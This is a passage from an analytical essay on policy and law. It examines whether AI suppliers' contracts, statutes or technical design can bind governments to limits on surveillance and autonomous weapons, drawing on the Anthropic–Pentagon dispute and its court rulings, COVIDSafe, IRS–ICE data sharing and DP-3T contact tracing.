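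Public pressure has worked faster than any of these remedies so far. OpenAI and the department strengthened the surveillance wording within three days, after hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position and users began a boycott. Supporters of contracts can fairly count this as a success, but the pressure depended on OpenAI publishing some of its terms, which suppliers don't have to do.

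### Google, xAI and the other suppliers

Google's agreement of April 2026 appears to be looser. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* relays a report that the agreement permits "any lawful government purpose". The parties reportedly agreed that the military shouldn't use Google's models for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But the contract gives Google no right to "control or veto" what the government does. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". If the reports are accurate, Google has neither Anthropic's firm prohibitions nor OpenAI's control over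 the software.

Even less is public about xAI, which agreed in February to supply its Grok models for classified systems. The Intercept found no oversight section in the documents it received on Google and xAI. This is weak evidence that their classified-network contracts lack one, because The Intercept had received only OpenAI's and was still waiting for theirs.

As the department gains suppliers, each supplier's contract becomes less able to hold it to limits. The department's loss if a supplier withdrew ($L$) was large when Anthropic was the first leading developer on the classified networks, and it is much smaller with eight companies under contract. The department says it wants several suppliers so that it doesn't depend on one, which is sensible for any buyer. But a developer that insists on a limit then has to expect a competitor to take the work without one. Altman told staff that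 at least one company, presumably xAI, would effectively tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want."

### People outside the United States

Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote their surveillance limits to protect Americans. Irion (2026), in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, objects that this leaves most of the world as a legitimate target. US law already permits the interception of foreigners' communications abroad, so an any-lawful-use clause gives them almost no protection. Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* similarly complains that companies with customers worldwide treat non-American users as "acceptable collateral".

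Unlike the surveillance limits, the limits on autonomous weapons don't depend on nationality, and they would mostly protect people abroad. A developer could write a surveillance limit that also applies regardless of nationality, but it would probably lose the contract, because gathering intelligence on foreigners is a large part of what such customers want the system for. Anthropic's policy expressly allowed some of this intelligence gathering.

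Irion doesn't expect contracts to restrain the military even at home, and she thinks only limits built into the model would restrain it reliably. She wants binding international rules instead. In the meantime, she argues, the EU should insist in its talks with Washington that Europeans' data get the same safeguards as Americans'.

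## The view that a government must be free to make any lawful use

Officials at the US Department of War think suppliers should not set their own limits on how the armed forces use AI. In their view, the law sets the limits on what the armed forces may do, and elected leaders decide how to act within them. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, made this the department's policy in a memorandum on 9 January 2026. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he told officials to put an any-lawful-use clause in every contract for AI services, in a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

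### Accountability and certainty

Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off a department's money, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. Hegseth made this point on 27 February, writing that the future of the armed forces was a matter for the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives". Amodei had conceded much of it in a public statement the day before. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

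The argument would hold even if a company's limits were wise. Another supplier might forbid the use of its models to help defend an ally whose government its executives disliked. Most people who support Anthropic's limits would want the Pentagon to be able to refuse that condition, so they need a reason beyond agreeing with Anthropic to treat it differently.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, focuses more on operations. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, he accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he objects to a supplier that takes on a critical military role and then keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. A commander who plans around a system has to know that it will do the task. Doubt about what a contract allows can cause problems even if the supplier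 never intervenes, and Anthropic and the department disagreed about what theirs allowed.

At a hearing in July, government lawyers called AI models "staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In a court filing, they warned that Anthropic could secretly alter a model's behaviour before delivering it.

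These arguments give a government good reason to refuse a supplier's conditions and buy elsewhere. It is much less clear whether they justify punishing the supplier, and the courts have had to decide that question.

### The ultimatum

The department hadn't previously treated Anthropic's limits as dangerous. While they were in force, it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement of its own. The demand to accept all lawful uses came that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform.

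From early December, Amodei and Michael, the department's negotiator, exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei argued for keeping the limit on surveillance because AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address", and the limit on lethal autonomous warfare because Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for it and a mistake could be grave. He offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

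Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government didn't dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. This second threat was hard to reconcile with the first, which treated the company as too dangerous to use.

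Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the department six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to make the designation. He also announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this meant that a firm that sold boots to the Army could no longer use Claude to answer customers' emails.

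Michael set out the written justification afterwards, in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law", and again when the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

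### One dispute under two statutes

Hegseth relied on two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10, which Congress passed in 2011, lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from the military's most sensitive information systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives agency heads a similar power over information technology more widely. Challenges under the 2018 law can go only to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one there and one in California. The D.C. Circuit decided the first in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

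The two laws define supply-chain risk slightly differently. Under section 3252, it is the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function "or otherwise subvert" it. Under the 2018 law, "any person" can pose the risk, and the law's list of acts ends with "or otherwise manipulate".

The early rulings differed. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California issued a preliminary injunction, temporarily blocking Trump's directive, Hegseth's directive and the section 3252 designation. The department could still stop using Claude by lawful means. On 8 April the Washington court refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department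 of War*. The department reaffirmed that designation on 3 June, and Anthropic filed a second petition to protect its position, according to Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026).

### The California judgment

On 27 August Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on nearly all its claims, ruling without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute. She held that section 3252 concerns covert acts by hostile parties, whereas Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. By then the government had stopped relying on its first argument, that the company might disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic had no means of doing so.

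The remaining claim was that the department could no longer trust Anthropic. Lin found that this distrust came mainly from the company's public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. Government lawyers replied that the department would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the contract term without commenting publicly. Lin wasn't persuaded, because the limits had been in place for two years without complaint and the punishment came the day after Amodei's statement. The government had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said, but in that case signing the department's terms would not have removed the risk.

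The supplier had a credible commitment problem, since a company cannot prove that it won't sabotage its product just by promising not to. But the department already had a better safeguard than a promise, because it tested every new version of Claude before using it and decided when to install it.

Lin also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. Hegseth had not seriously considered milder measures, which the statute requires him to do. The department's rules call for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

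### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit denied Anthropic's petitions by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The disagreement over a military operation abroad had also left the department unsure that Claude would perform as needed.

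At the hearing in May, both judges dwelt on how unpredictable AI models are. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao as saying, "This is a fundamental black box." But that is true of every large model, including those of Anthropic's competitors.

According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, the majority decided that a supply-chain risk does not require bad intent. The majority looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". It took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow. A company therefore fits the definition of a supply-chain risk if it controls its product so that the product declines certain tasks, even if the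 company is open about this and means well.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the department considers unreasonable. In May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

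Her reading seems more natural because the general word comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and readers usually interpret such a word from the words around it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that Congress's statements about the threats it had in mind also count against the majority's dictionary definitions. But the phrase "any person" supports the majority, because Congress could have written "adversary" again and didn't.

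### Why both rulings can stand

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Government action under review | Trump's and Hegseth's directives; section 3252 designation | Designation under the 2018 law |
| Who can pose a risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Does Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes |
| Main reason for the government's action | Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of a contract term |
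| Notice to Anthropic | Too late | Prompt, with a fair chance to respond |

Each court reviewed actions that the other did not. The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. Under the California judgment, other agencies may still buy from Anthropic, and defence contractors may use Claude in unrelated business.

The courts' accounts of the government's motive are harder to reconcile, since both concern the same officials acting in the same week. They differ partly because Lin was also judging two social media posts full of insults, including Trump's "Leftwing nut jobs", while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a formal determination. The D.C. Circuit also deferred more to the department on national security.

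Both outcomes could still change. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was apparently still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). He notes that the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government had appealed against the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, but that court paused the appeal at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

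### A standard clause for the rest of government

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, agreed in August 2025 to supply Claude to all three branches. It suspended Anthropic's models on its own AI platform as soon as Trump gave his order. In March 2026 it proposed a contract clause that would extend the department's principle to other agencies by giving the government an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI system for any lawful purpose. It revised the draft in June.

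"Irrevocable" is the most important word in the March proposal, because it would take away much of a supplier's power to withdraw its system after misuse. The clause would also reverse the usual bargaining over commercial software, so that a seller would have to negotiate for any limit on use.

The arguments for the department's policy are weaker for civilian agencies. Elected leaders answer for them too, but an office that processes housing loans can usually wait while its lawyers settle a disagreement with a supplier.

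### What "lawful" leaves open

Amodei argued that surveillance law lags behind what AI makes possible, such as combining scattered records about millions of people. A supporter of the department's position can answer that Congress should then change the law, and that a company's executives have no special right to fill the gap. That is a fair answer about who should ultimately decide, but until Congress acts, an any-lawful-use clause allows the use wherever the law is unsettled.

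His point about weapons is different, because a use can be lawful even when the product doesn't work for it. Manufacturers routinely state what their products can't safely do, and a crane maker doesn't take control of a building site by setting a maximum load. The comparison is imperfect because the department tests the models itself and may know more than Anthropic about how they perform in its own systems. A limit based on reliability should also be temporary, ending as models improve.

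A more basic difficulty is that the government helps decide what counts as lawful, as the department does with its own directive on autonomous weapons. In the dispute, the government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic. Yet he never withdrew the ban, and at the injunction hearing the lawyers would not agree to an order blocking it. At another hearing, a government lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

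Defenders of the department can reply that the system worked, because a judge stopped the ban within a month. She could because Hegseth had announced it publicly and Anthropic could afford to sue. Surveillance is usually secret, and its targets usually can't afford to sue, so an unlawful use of AI against them could continue for years before a court considered it. Even then, the judges might defer to the department, as the D.C. Circuit did.

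### Holding a limit against a powerful customer

Anthropic kept its two limits under severe pressure. It estimated that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. But it had a product that the government still wanted. In April senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, Anthropic's new model, and the NSA reportedly began using it. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts would have found it far harder to refuse.

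The refusal did much less for the people whom the limits were supposed to protect. The department could still turn to other suppliers. Lin stressed that it may choose its suppliers, so even complete victory in both courts would only restore Anthropic's right to compete for the work. An essay in Lawfare made a similar point against the government, that it needs no extraordinary powers to "break up with a vendor". Since the government can escape a supplier's limits with its ordinary powers, the extraordinary ones mainly serve to deter other suppliers from asking for limits.

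The D.C. Circuit's reading would strengthen that effect by giving suppliers that want to avoid Anthropic's treatment a reason to offer limits they cannot enforce. Anthropic had no means of enforcing its two limits on classified networks, and at least one of the refusals the government complained about came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, at a public health agency. OpenAI, by contrast, runs software that can block the military's requests. If controlling a product so that it declines certain tasks is enough to make a supplier a risk, OpenAI fits the definition at least as well as Anthropic does, and is safe only while the department finds its restrictions reasonable.

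## The view that only legislation binds

The digital rights group EFF supported Anthropic in court, but it doesn't want privacy to depend on a company's willingness to refuse the government. According to EFF's *The Anthropic-DOD Conflict* (2026), it is good when chief executives do the right thing, but this is "not a sustainable or reliable solution", and Congress and the courts should be the ones to limit surveillance. Amodei similarly told an interviewer, "I actually do believe it is Congress's job," when speaking about the bulk data on Americans that agencies can legally buy.

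Anthropic's victory in California did not solve this problem, because the ruling against retaliation gave nobody a right not to be watched. EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) points out that Judge Lin also left open whether a company's choices about how customers may use its technology are themselves protected speech.

A statute can bind far more people than a contract can. It applies to every agency and supplier, so a developer that respects a limit doesn't lose the work to a competitor that ignores it. It also binds officials who take office years later, and it can make violations punishable by prison. Changing it normally takes a public vote. In the inequality used earlier, the penalties raise $L$ and the need for a vote raises $K$. The effect on $p$ is less certain, because a law can forbid a use without giving anyone the means to discover it.

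The timing of safeguards also matters. *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (2026) argues on behalf of EFF that governments must not adopt powerful new technologies without also adopting strong safeguards for constitutional rights. If the safeguards come later, legislators have to take a tool away from agencies that already rely on it.

### What legislators can write into a law

The best-known general rule is purpose limitation, in Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR. Article 6(4) lists what the holder must consider when judging whether a new use is compatible with the old purpose:

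- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context of collection, especially the relationship between the holder and the people concerned
- the nature of the data, such as whether it concerns health or criminal convictions
- the possible consequences for those people
- safeguards such as encryption, or replacing names with codes

Suppose a city's bicycle-hire scheme wants to reuse its trip records. Using them to decide where to put new docking stations easily passes the test, because the new purpose is close to the original one and nobody is harmed. Selling them to a life insurer that wants to know who exercises fails on almost every factor. Most real proposals fall somewhere in between, and the regulation doesn't specify how much weight each factor carries. The data holder also applies the test itself, at least until a regulator or court reviews the case. A holder that gets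 the answer wrong can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The holder can skip the test if a law authorises the new use as a necessary and proportionate way to protect interests such as public security. A legislature can therefore permit a use that would fail on all five factors, much as the EU did when it opened Eurodac to the police.

Legislators can also amend the test. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package under which reuse for scientific research, archiving or statistics would count as compatible without an assessment of the five factors. The present text already favours such reuse, but the proposal also defined scientific research broadly enough to include work with a commercial aim. Another clause confirmed that developers can rely on their "legitimate interests" to train AI on personal data,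 with some safeguards. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 goes further in one respect, as it lists purposes that count as compatible automatically, including detecting crime, and lets a minister add to the list by regulations.

Narrower laws can leave less to judgement. The American census statute lets the Census Bureau use people's answers only for statistics and bars everyone outside the bureau's sworn staff from seeing individual forms. A tax official who wants the forms doesn't have to judge whether the new use is compatible with the census, because the statute forbids it.

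A sunset clause works differently, because the power expires unless legislators renew it. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the US government used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, was originally due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress renewed it several times while the public didn't know about the bulk collection. After Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013, the next deadline forced a debate, and in 2015 Congress ended the programme. The rest of the expanded power lapsed in March 2020, when Congress failed to agree on a renewal. The deadlines did little until the public knew about the bulk collection, and then became quite powerful.

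### Australia's COVIDSafe law

Australia released its contact-tracing app, COVIDSafe, on 26 April 2020, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Privacy Amendment (Public Health Contact Information) Bill 2020* (2020). Like TraceTogether, the app logged Bluetooth contacts between phones. The health minister had issued legally binding rules the day before. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Explanatory Statement* (2020) describes a ban on using the data for law enforcement, except to punish breaches of the rules. Because a minister could withdraw such rules, Parliament put the protections into an Act in mid-May. Singapore passed its law almost a year after launching its app, and only after the promise had failed.

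The Act made it a crime to collect, use or disclose the app's data except for a short list of purposes. State and territory health officials could use it for contact tracing once an infected user had agreed to upload it. The body running the central database could use it to keep the system working and secure, and investigators could use it to prosecute breaches of the Act. The maximum penalty was five years in prison and a fine of A$63,000 per offence (Sarcevic, 2020, *Legislation passed to protect COVIDSafe app data*). The protections covered the app as released before the Act began, so they also applied to people who had joined early (Federal Register of Legislation, 2020).

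Section 94ZD dealt with the problem that had caught out Balakrishnan. It cancelled the effect of any other Australian law that would permit or require a forbidden use, so an old or general power could not override the promise by accident. A later Act could restore police access only if it did so expressly, so a future government would have to ask Parliament openly.

The Act also made it an offence to require anyone to use the app, so an employer or a shop couldn't make it a condition of entry. Phones deleted their records after 21 days. The health minister had to end the scheme once satisfied that the app was no longer needed or no longer likely to be effective, and the administrator then had to delete the central database. This was a weaker guarantee than a fixed end date because it depended on the minister's judgment. The scheme ended in August 2022.

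Intelligence agencies had a narrow exception. An agency that copies the contents of a phone under a warrant, for example, may also pick up the app's encrypted log. *Cross-agency matters*, from the inspector-general who oversees Australia's intelligence agencies (IGIS), explains that this was not an offence if the agency deleted the data as soon as practicable after noticing it and hadn't otherwise used, accessed or disclosed it. iTnews' *COVIDSafe data 'incidentally' collected by intelligence agencies in first six months* reported that agencies did collect data this way. The inspector-general found no evidence that any agency had decrypted or used the data, and reached a similar conclusion for November 2021 to May 2022, according to *COVIDSafe Report November 2021–May 2022* (2022), from the country's privacy regulator (OAIC).

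These findings are better evidence than Singapore's figures on police use, because the inspector didn't work for the agencies and had the power to examine their records. The exception still had a weakness, because the duty to delete began only when an agency became aware of the data. An agency that never looked closely at its files could keep the data for years without breaking the law.

It is also unclear how much the limit was ever tested. When the health minister, Mark Butler, shut the app down, he said that it had cost A$21 million and found only two infected people whom manual tracing had missed. A log that helped health officials so little would probably have been of little use to the police either. The Act didn't cover SafeWA, Western Australia's own check-in app, so its data had almost no protection at first. The state had told people that SafeWA was for contact tracing, but police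 obtained its data for criminal investigations, including a murder investigation, before the state's parliament banned the practice in June 2021.

### American tax records

COVIDSafe lasted little more than two years, but for nearly fifty years section 6103 of the US tax code has had to protect records that other agencies badly want. Its general rule is that "returns and return information shall be confidential" unless the code authorises disclosure. The U.S. Code's *Confidentiality and disclosure of returns and return information* defines return information to include people's identity, income and debts, and even whether the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is examining their return.

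Congress wrote the rule in 1976, after Watergate had exposed White House efforts to harass its enemies. According to a brief by 85 members of Congress, published by the Congressional Hispanic Caucus (2026), the IRS had been sending other agencies about 80 million transcripts a year, and one senator called it a "lending library". The rule's exceptions now fill thirteen lettered subsections. Some were added in the way supporters of legislation would hope. For example, when the Department of Education wanted tax data to assess student aid, the Treasury replied that this would need Congress's authorisation, and Congress added an exception.

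The relevant exception covers criminal investigations unrelated to tax. In 1976 an agency needed a judge's order to get even an address that a taxpayer had supplied. Congress relaxed this in 1978 and adopted roughly the present text in 1982. Under that text, a senior official must ask in writing and give the taxpayer's name and address, the tax period, the law under which the investigation is proceeding, and the specific reason the information is relevant. The IRS may disclose it only to staff "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation, who may use it only for that purpose.

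The IRS itself had also given immigrants assurances. Since 1996 it has issued tax numbers to people who can't get a Social Security number, including many who are in the country illegally, and told them that the numbers were for tax use only. In November 2024 it stated that no provision of federal law authorised disclosing tax information to enforce immigration law. People using these numbers filed about 3.8 million returns for 2022 and paid $17.3 billion. Their returns also gave the government current addresses for people it might later want to deport, and so a reason to break its assurances, which is almost a textbook case of time inconsistency.

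On 7 April 2025 the IRS signed an agreement to share data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Several IRS officials left over it, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Violated Privacy Law in ICE Data Sharing, Judge Confirms* (2026). The IRS refused ICE's first request, which was for the addresses of 7.6 million people. ICE then requested addresses for 1.28 million people, and in summer 2025 the IRS sent 47,289 addresses to one ICE employee. For 90% of those addresses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), a computer compared the name and tax number in ICE's file with IRS records, but not the address. ICE's address field only had to contain a five- or nine-digit number that could pass for a postcode, and some entries read "Unknown Address". The IRS later estimated that incomplete entries like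 these affected under 5% of the people whose addresses it had sent.

The resulting lawsuits have gone in different directions:

| Case | What the plaintiffs challenged | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* | The agreement as written | D.C. Circuit, 24 February 2026: no injunction, because the law probably allows it |
| *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. IRS* | The way the IRS carried it out | D.C. Circuit, 8 September 2026: sharing blocked, because it probably broke the law |
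| *Community Economic Development Center v. Bessent* | ICE's use of the data, among other things | Massachusetts district court, 5 February 2026: ICE may not use it; appeal pending |

The February ruling depended on the definition of "taxpayer return information". The criminal exception covers return information other than this, meaning anything except what taxpayers supplied themselves. Although taxpayers supply their addresses on tax returns, a further clause excludes a taxpayer's identity, which includes the address, from the definition for this purpose. The court therefore held that the IRS could disclose an address in reply to a proper request. It gave little weight to the agency's earlier view that the exception didn't cover requests for addresses alone. Immigrants who had relied on the IRS's assurances had been relying partly on the agency's reading of the statute, which is much easier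 to change than the statute itself.

In September a different panel looked at what the IRS had actually done. It found that the procedure probably broke the law in at least two ways, because ICE didn't have to supply an address for each taxpayer and because the data also went to people who weren't personally and directly engaged in an investigation. Government lawyers had argued that an officer could be personally engaged in an investigation that "starts with a high-level view of agency data". If that were enough, the condition would hardly restrict anything. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026) reports that the court called another government argument "weak sauce" and told officials that they could face civil and criminal penalties for wilful disclosures.

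At a hearing in October, judges of the First Circuit, which covers Massachusetts, suggested that the government's reading could expose nearly anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. They do not appear to have ruled yet.

The statute did a good deal here that a contract couldn't have done. Taxpayers' organisations and unions could sue without being a party to any deal, and the IRS had to explain its matching procedure in court. Without the lawsuits, the public might never have heard of "Unknown Address". The conditions on requests made bulk sharing illegal because they require human attention to each case, which nobody can give to 1.28 million people.

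But the first injunction came in November 2025, months after the addresses had left the IRS. A judge can forbid ICE to use them, but its staff will still know what they have already seen. The ruling also leaves open a narrower version of the programme, in which each request gives a complete address and names the investigators who will receive the reply. The loss of trust may outlast the case. The brief cites an estimate by the Budget Lab at Yale that weakening the confidentiality rule could cost the government $313 billion in revenue over a decade, because immigrants would stop filing tax returns.

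Congress had declined several times to permit this kind of sharing. In 1981 the House struck out a plan to let the president obtain taxpayers' addresses to find men who hadn't registered for military service, and in 2006 two proposals to open tax data to immigration authorities failed. The government got around these refusals by reinterpreting the existing statute. $K$ looks high because repealing a statute is hard, but $K$ can be close to zero for an official willing to act first and defend a new reading later.

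### Routine use and national security

Most American government records have weaker protection than tax returns. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally requires a person's written consent before an agency discloses their record, but it makes an exception for a "routine use", defined as a use compatible with the purpose of collection. This resembles the European test without the five factors. To add a routine use, an agency needs nobody's approval. It only has to announce the use in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, and allow 30 days for comments. Agencies often publish long lists of routine uses, many of them copied from one system to the next. The Act also covers only citizens and permanent residents, so it does not protect many of the people with most to fear from immigration enforcement.

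Even a clear breach may have few consequences. During one investigation, the Social Security Administration gave transport officials records showing that a pilot, Stanmore Cooper, had HIV. He sued under the Privacy Act for the distress this caused. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that the Act compensates people only for financial losses, and he had claimed none.

National security exemptions exclude whole areas of government from a law. The EU's AI Act bans some practices, such as building face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photos from the internet. But Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity" using them, so the exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies. The Act therefore wouldn't settle a dispute over autonomous weapons between an EU country and a developer like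 Anthropic. It would apply again if the police later used the same system for ordinary crime.

The gap has a legal basis in the EU's treaties, which leave national security to member states. But in 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that a government can't escape EU privacy law simply by invoking national security when it orders telephone companies to hand over their customers' data. The exemption is therefore most secure for activities the state carries out itself.

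Britain's intelligence agencies have their own data protection law, which includes a form of purpose limitation. An agency can set that rule aside when national security requires it, and a certificate signed by a minister is conclusive proof of the need unless someone affected successfully appeals, which few people can do if they don't know about the use. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, concludes that these agencies use AI with "few guardrails or consequences". That may be a little harsh, because the agencies still need warrants for many of their large datasets, and judicial commissioners review those warrants. But in 2024 Parliament loosened the rules for datasets in which people supposedly have little expectation of privacy, and AI has made this kind of scattered material more revealing.

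The case for some exemption is reasonable, since a spy agency can't publish its purposes in a gazette. But secrecy is a reason for a different kind of check, such as the inspector's review of Australian agencies' records, and a much weaker reason for having no limit on use.

### Data the government buys

Purpose limits in a statute like section 6103 apply to records the government collects, so an agency may avoid them by buying similar information from a company. According to EFF, Customs and Border Protection has bought data from the online advertising industry, ICE has used a tool that maps millions of phones, and the office that coordinates American intelligence has proposed a central marketplace for such purchases. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a phone company. Agencies have taken the position that this ruling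 does not apply to data they buy on the open market.

A bill to close this gap passed the House of Representatives in 2024, but the Senate stopped it. In *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) imagines what could follow if officials used purchased records to identify the people behind anonymous accounts that post about a protest, and had cameras watch for them before it started. He argues that all the technology for this exists and that a government could at least claim in court that existing laws allow it. He thinks earlier surveillance did less harm than people feared partly because agencies had more data than they could analyse.

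States can also restrict what data companies collect and sell. Epstein (2026), in *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State*, argues for such a law in Massachusetts, where the state Senate had passed a bill by February. A broker can't sell location records it was never allowed to gather, so this approach would work without the cooperation of any federal agency. That independence matters to Epstein's argument because he also writes that "the White House ignores the law".

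### Who enforces a law against the government

The tax case suggests that Epstein is not entirely right and that passing more laws can help, since the government lost in court and the IRS then admitted its mistakes. But it also shows that much depends on who can bring a case. The U.S. Code's *Unauthorized disclosure of information* makes it a crime to disclose tax information without authorisation, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. In January 2024 a court gave that sentence to Charles Littlejohn, a former IRS contractor who had leaked the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people. Littlejohn had acted against the government's wishes. When officials disclose data because their superiors want them to, the same government decides whether to prosecute, and the members of Congress point out in their brief that the taxpayers concerned have no way of knowing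 about the disclosure. A statute that lets outsiders sue, or gives an independent inspector access to the records, doesn't rely on a government to prosecute itself.

Delay can weaken a law before it applies. The AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems, which include many used by police and border authorities, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

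A legislature can also take a protection away, and it is most likely to do so when the protection matters most. In March 1942, a few months after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Congress suspended census confidentiality for the duration of the war. In 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry living in and around Washington. This was lawful, and Congress had voted publicly to allow it, but the disclosure stayed hidden until two researchers, William Seltzer and Margo Anderson, documented it in 2007.

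## The view that systems should be built so that the promise can be checked or cannot be broken

In 1942 Congress could lift census confidentiality because the Census Bureau still had the forms. Supporters of this view would rather not give a legislature, agency or company that choice. They want engineers to build systems so that whoever made the promise can't misuse the data, or so that outsiders will notice any misuse.

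Making a promise checkable and making it unbreakable are separate aims. Removing the ability to misuse something lowers the promisor's gain ($V$) or raises the effort of making the change ($K$), while making misuse detectable raises $p$. Nobody can misuse a deleted record, even if no one is checking. A search log that can't be altered may expose a police officer who looks up his ex-wife's car, but only after he has found the car.

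In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) argued that AI developers should make "verifiable claims", meaning statements that people can test against evidence. They compared this with flying, where passengers trust aircraft manufacturers mainly because of the technologies, laws and institutions that keep aircraft safe, rather than because of the manufacturers' publicity about safety. They also warned that some important claims can't be verified, and that verification alone doesn't give a developer a reason to behave well.

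### Contact tracing without a central record

The best example of the first aim comes from the pandemic. In spring 2020 a group of mostly European researchers designed a system called DP-3T, which could warn people that they had been near someone infected without giving any authority a record of who had met whom. As Troncoso, Payer and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*, explained, they wanted technical limits to stop anyone from widening the system's purposes after the crisis. The simplest of their three versions works like this:

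1. Each day the phone calculates a new secret number, called a seed, from the previous day's seed. It uses a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse.
2. From the seed it generates that day's random-looking codes and broadcasts them over Bluetooth in random order. A phone that changes its code every 15 minutes needs 96 a day.
3. Other phones nearby store each code they receive, with the date and the signal strength, which gives a rough idea of distance. They send none of this to a server.
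4. A user who tests positive can upload the seed for the first day on which they were contagious. Their phone then picks a completely new seed, so that nobody can use the old one to follow it.
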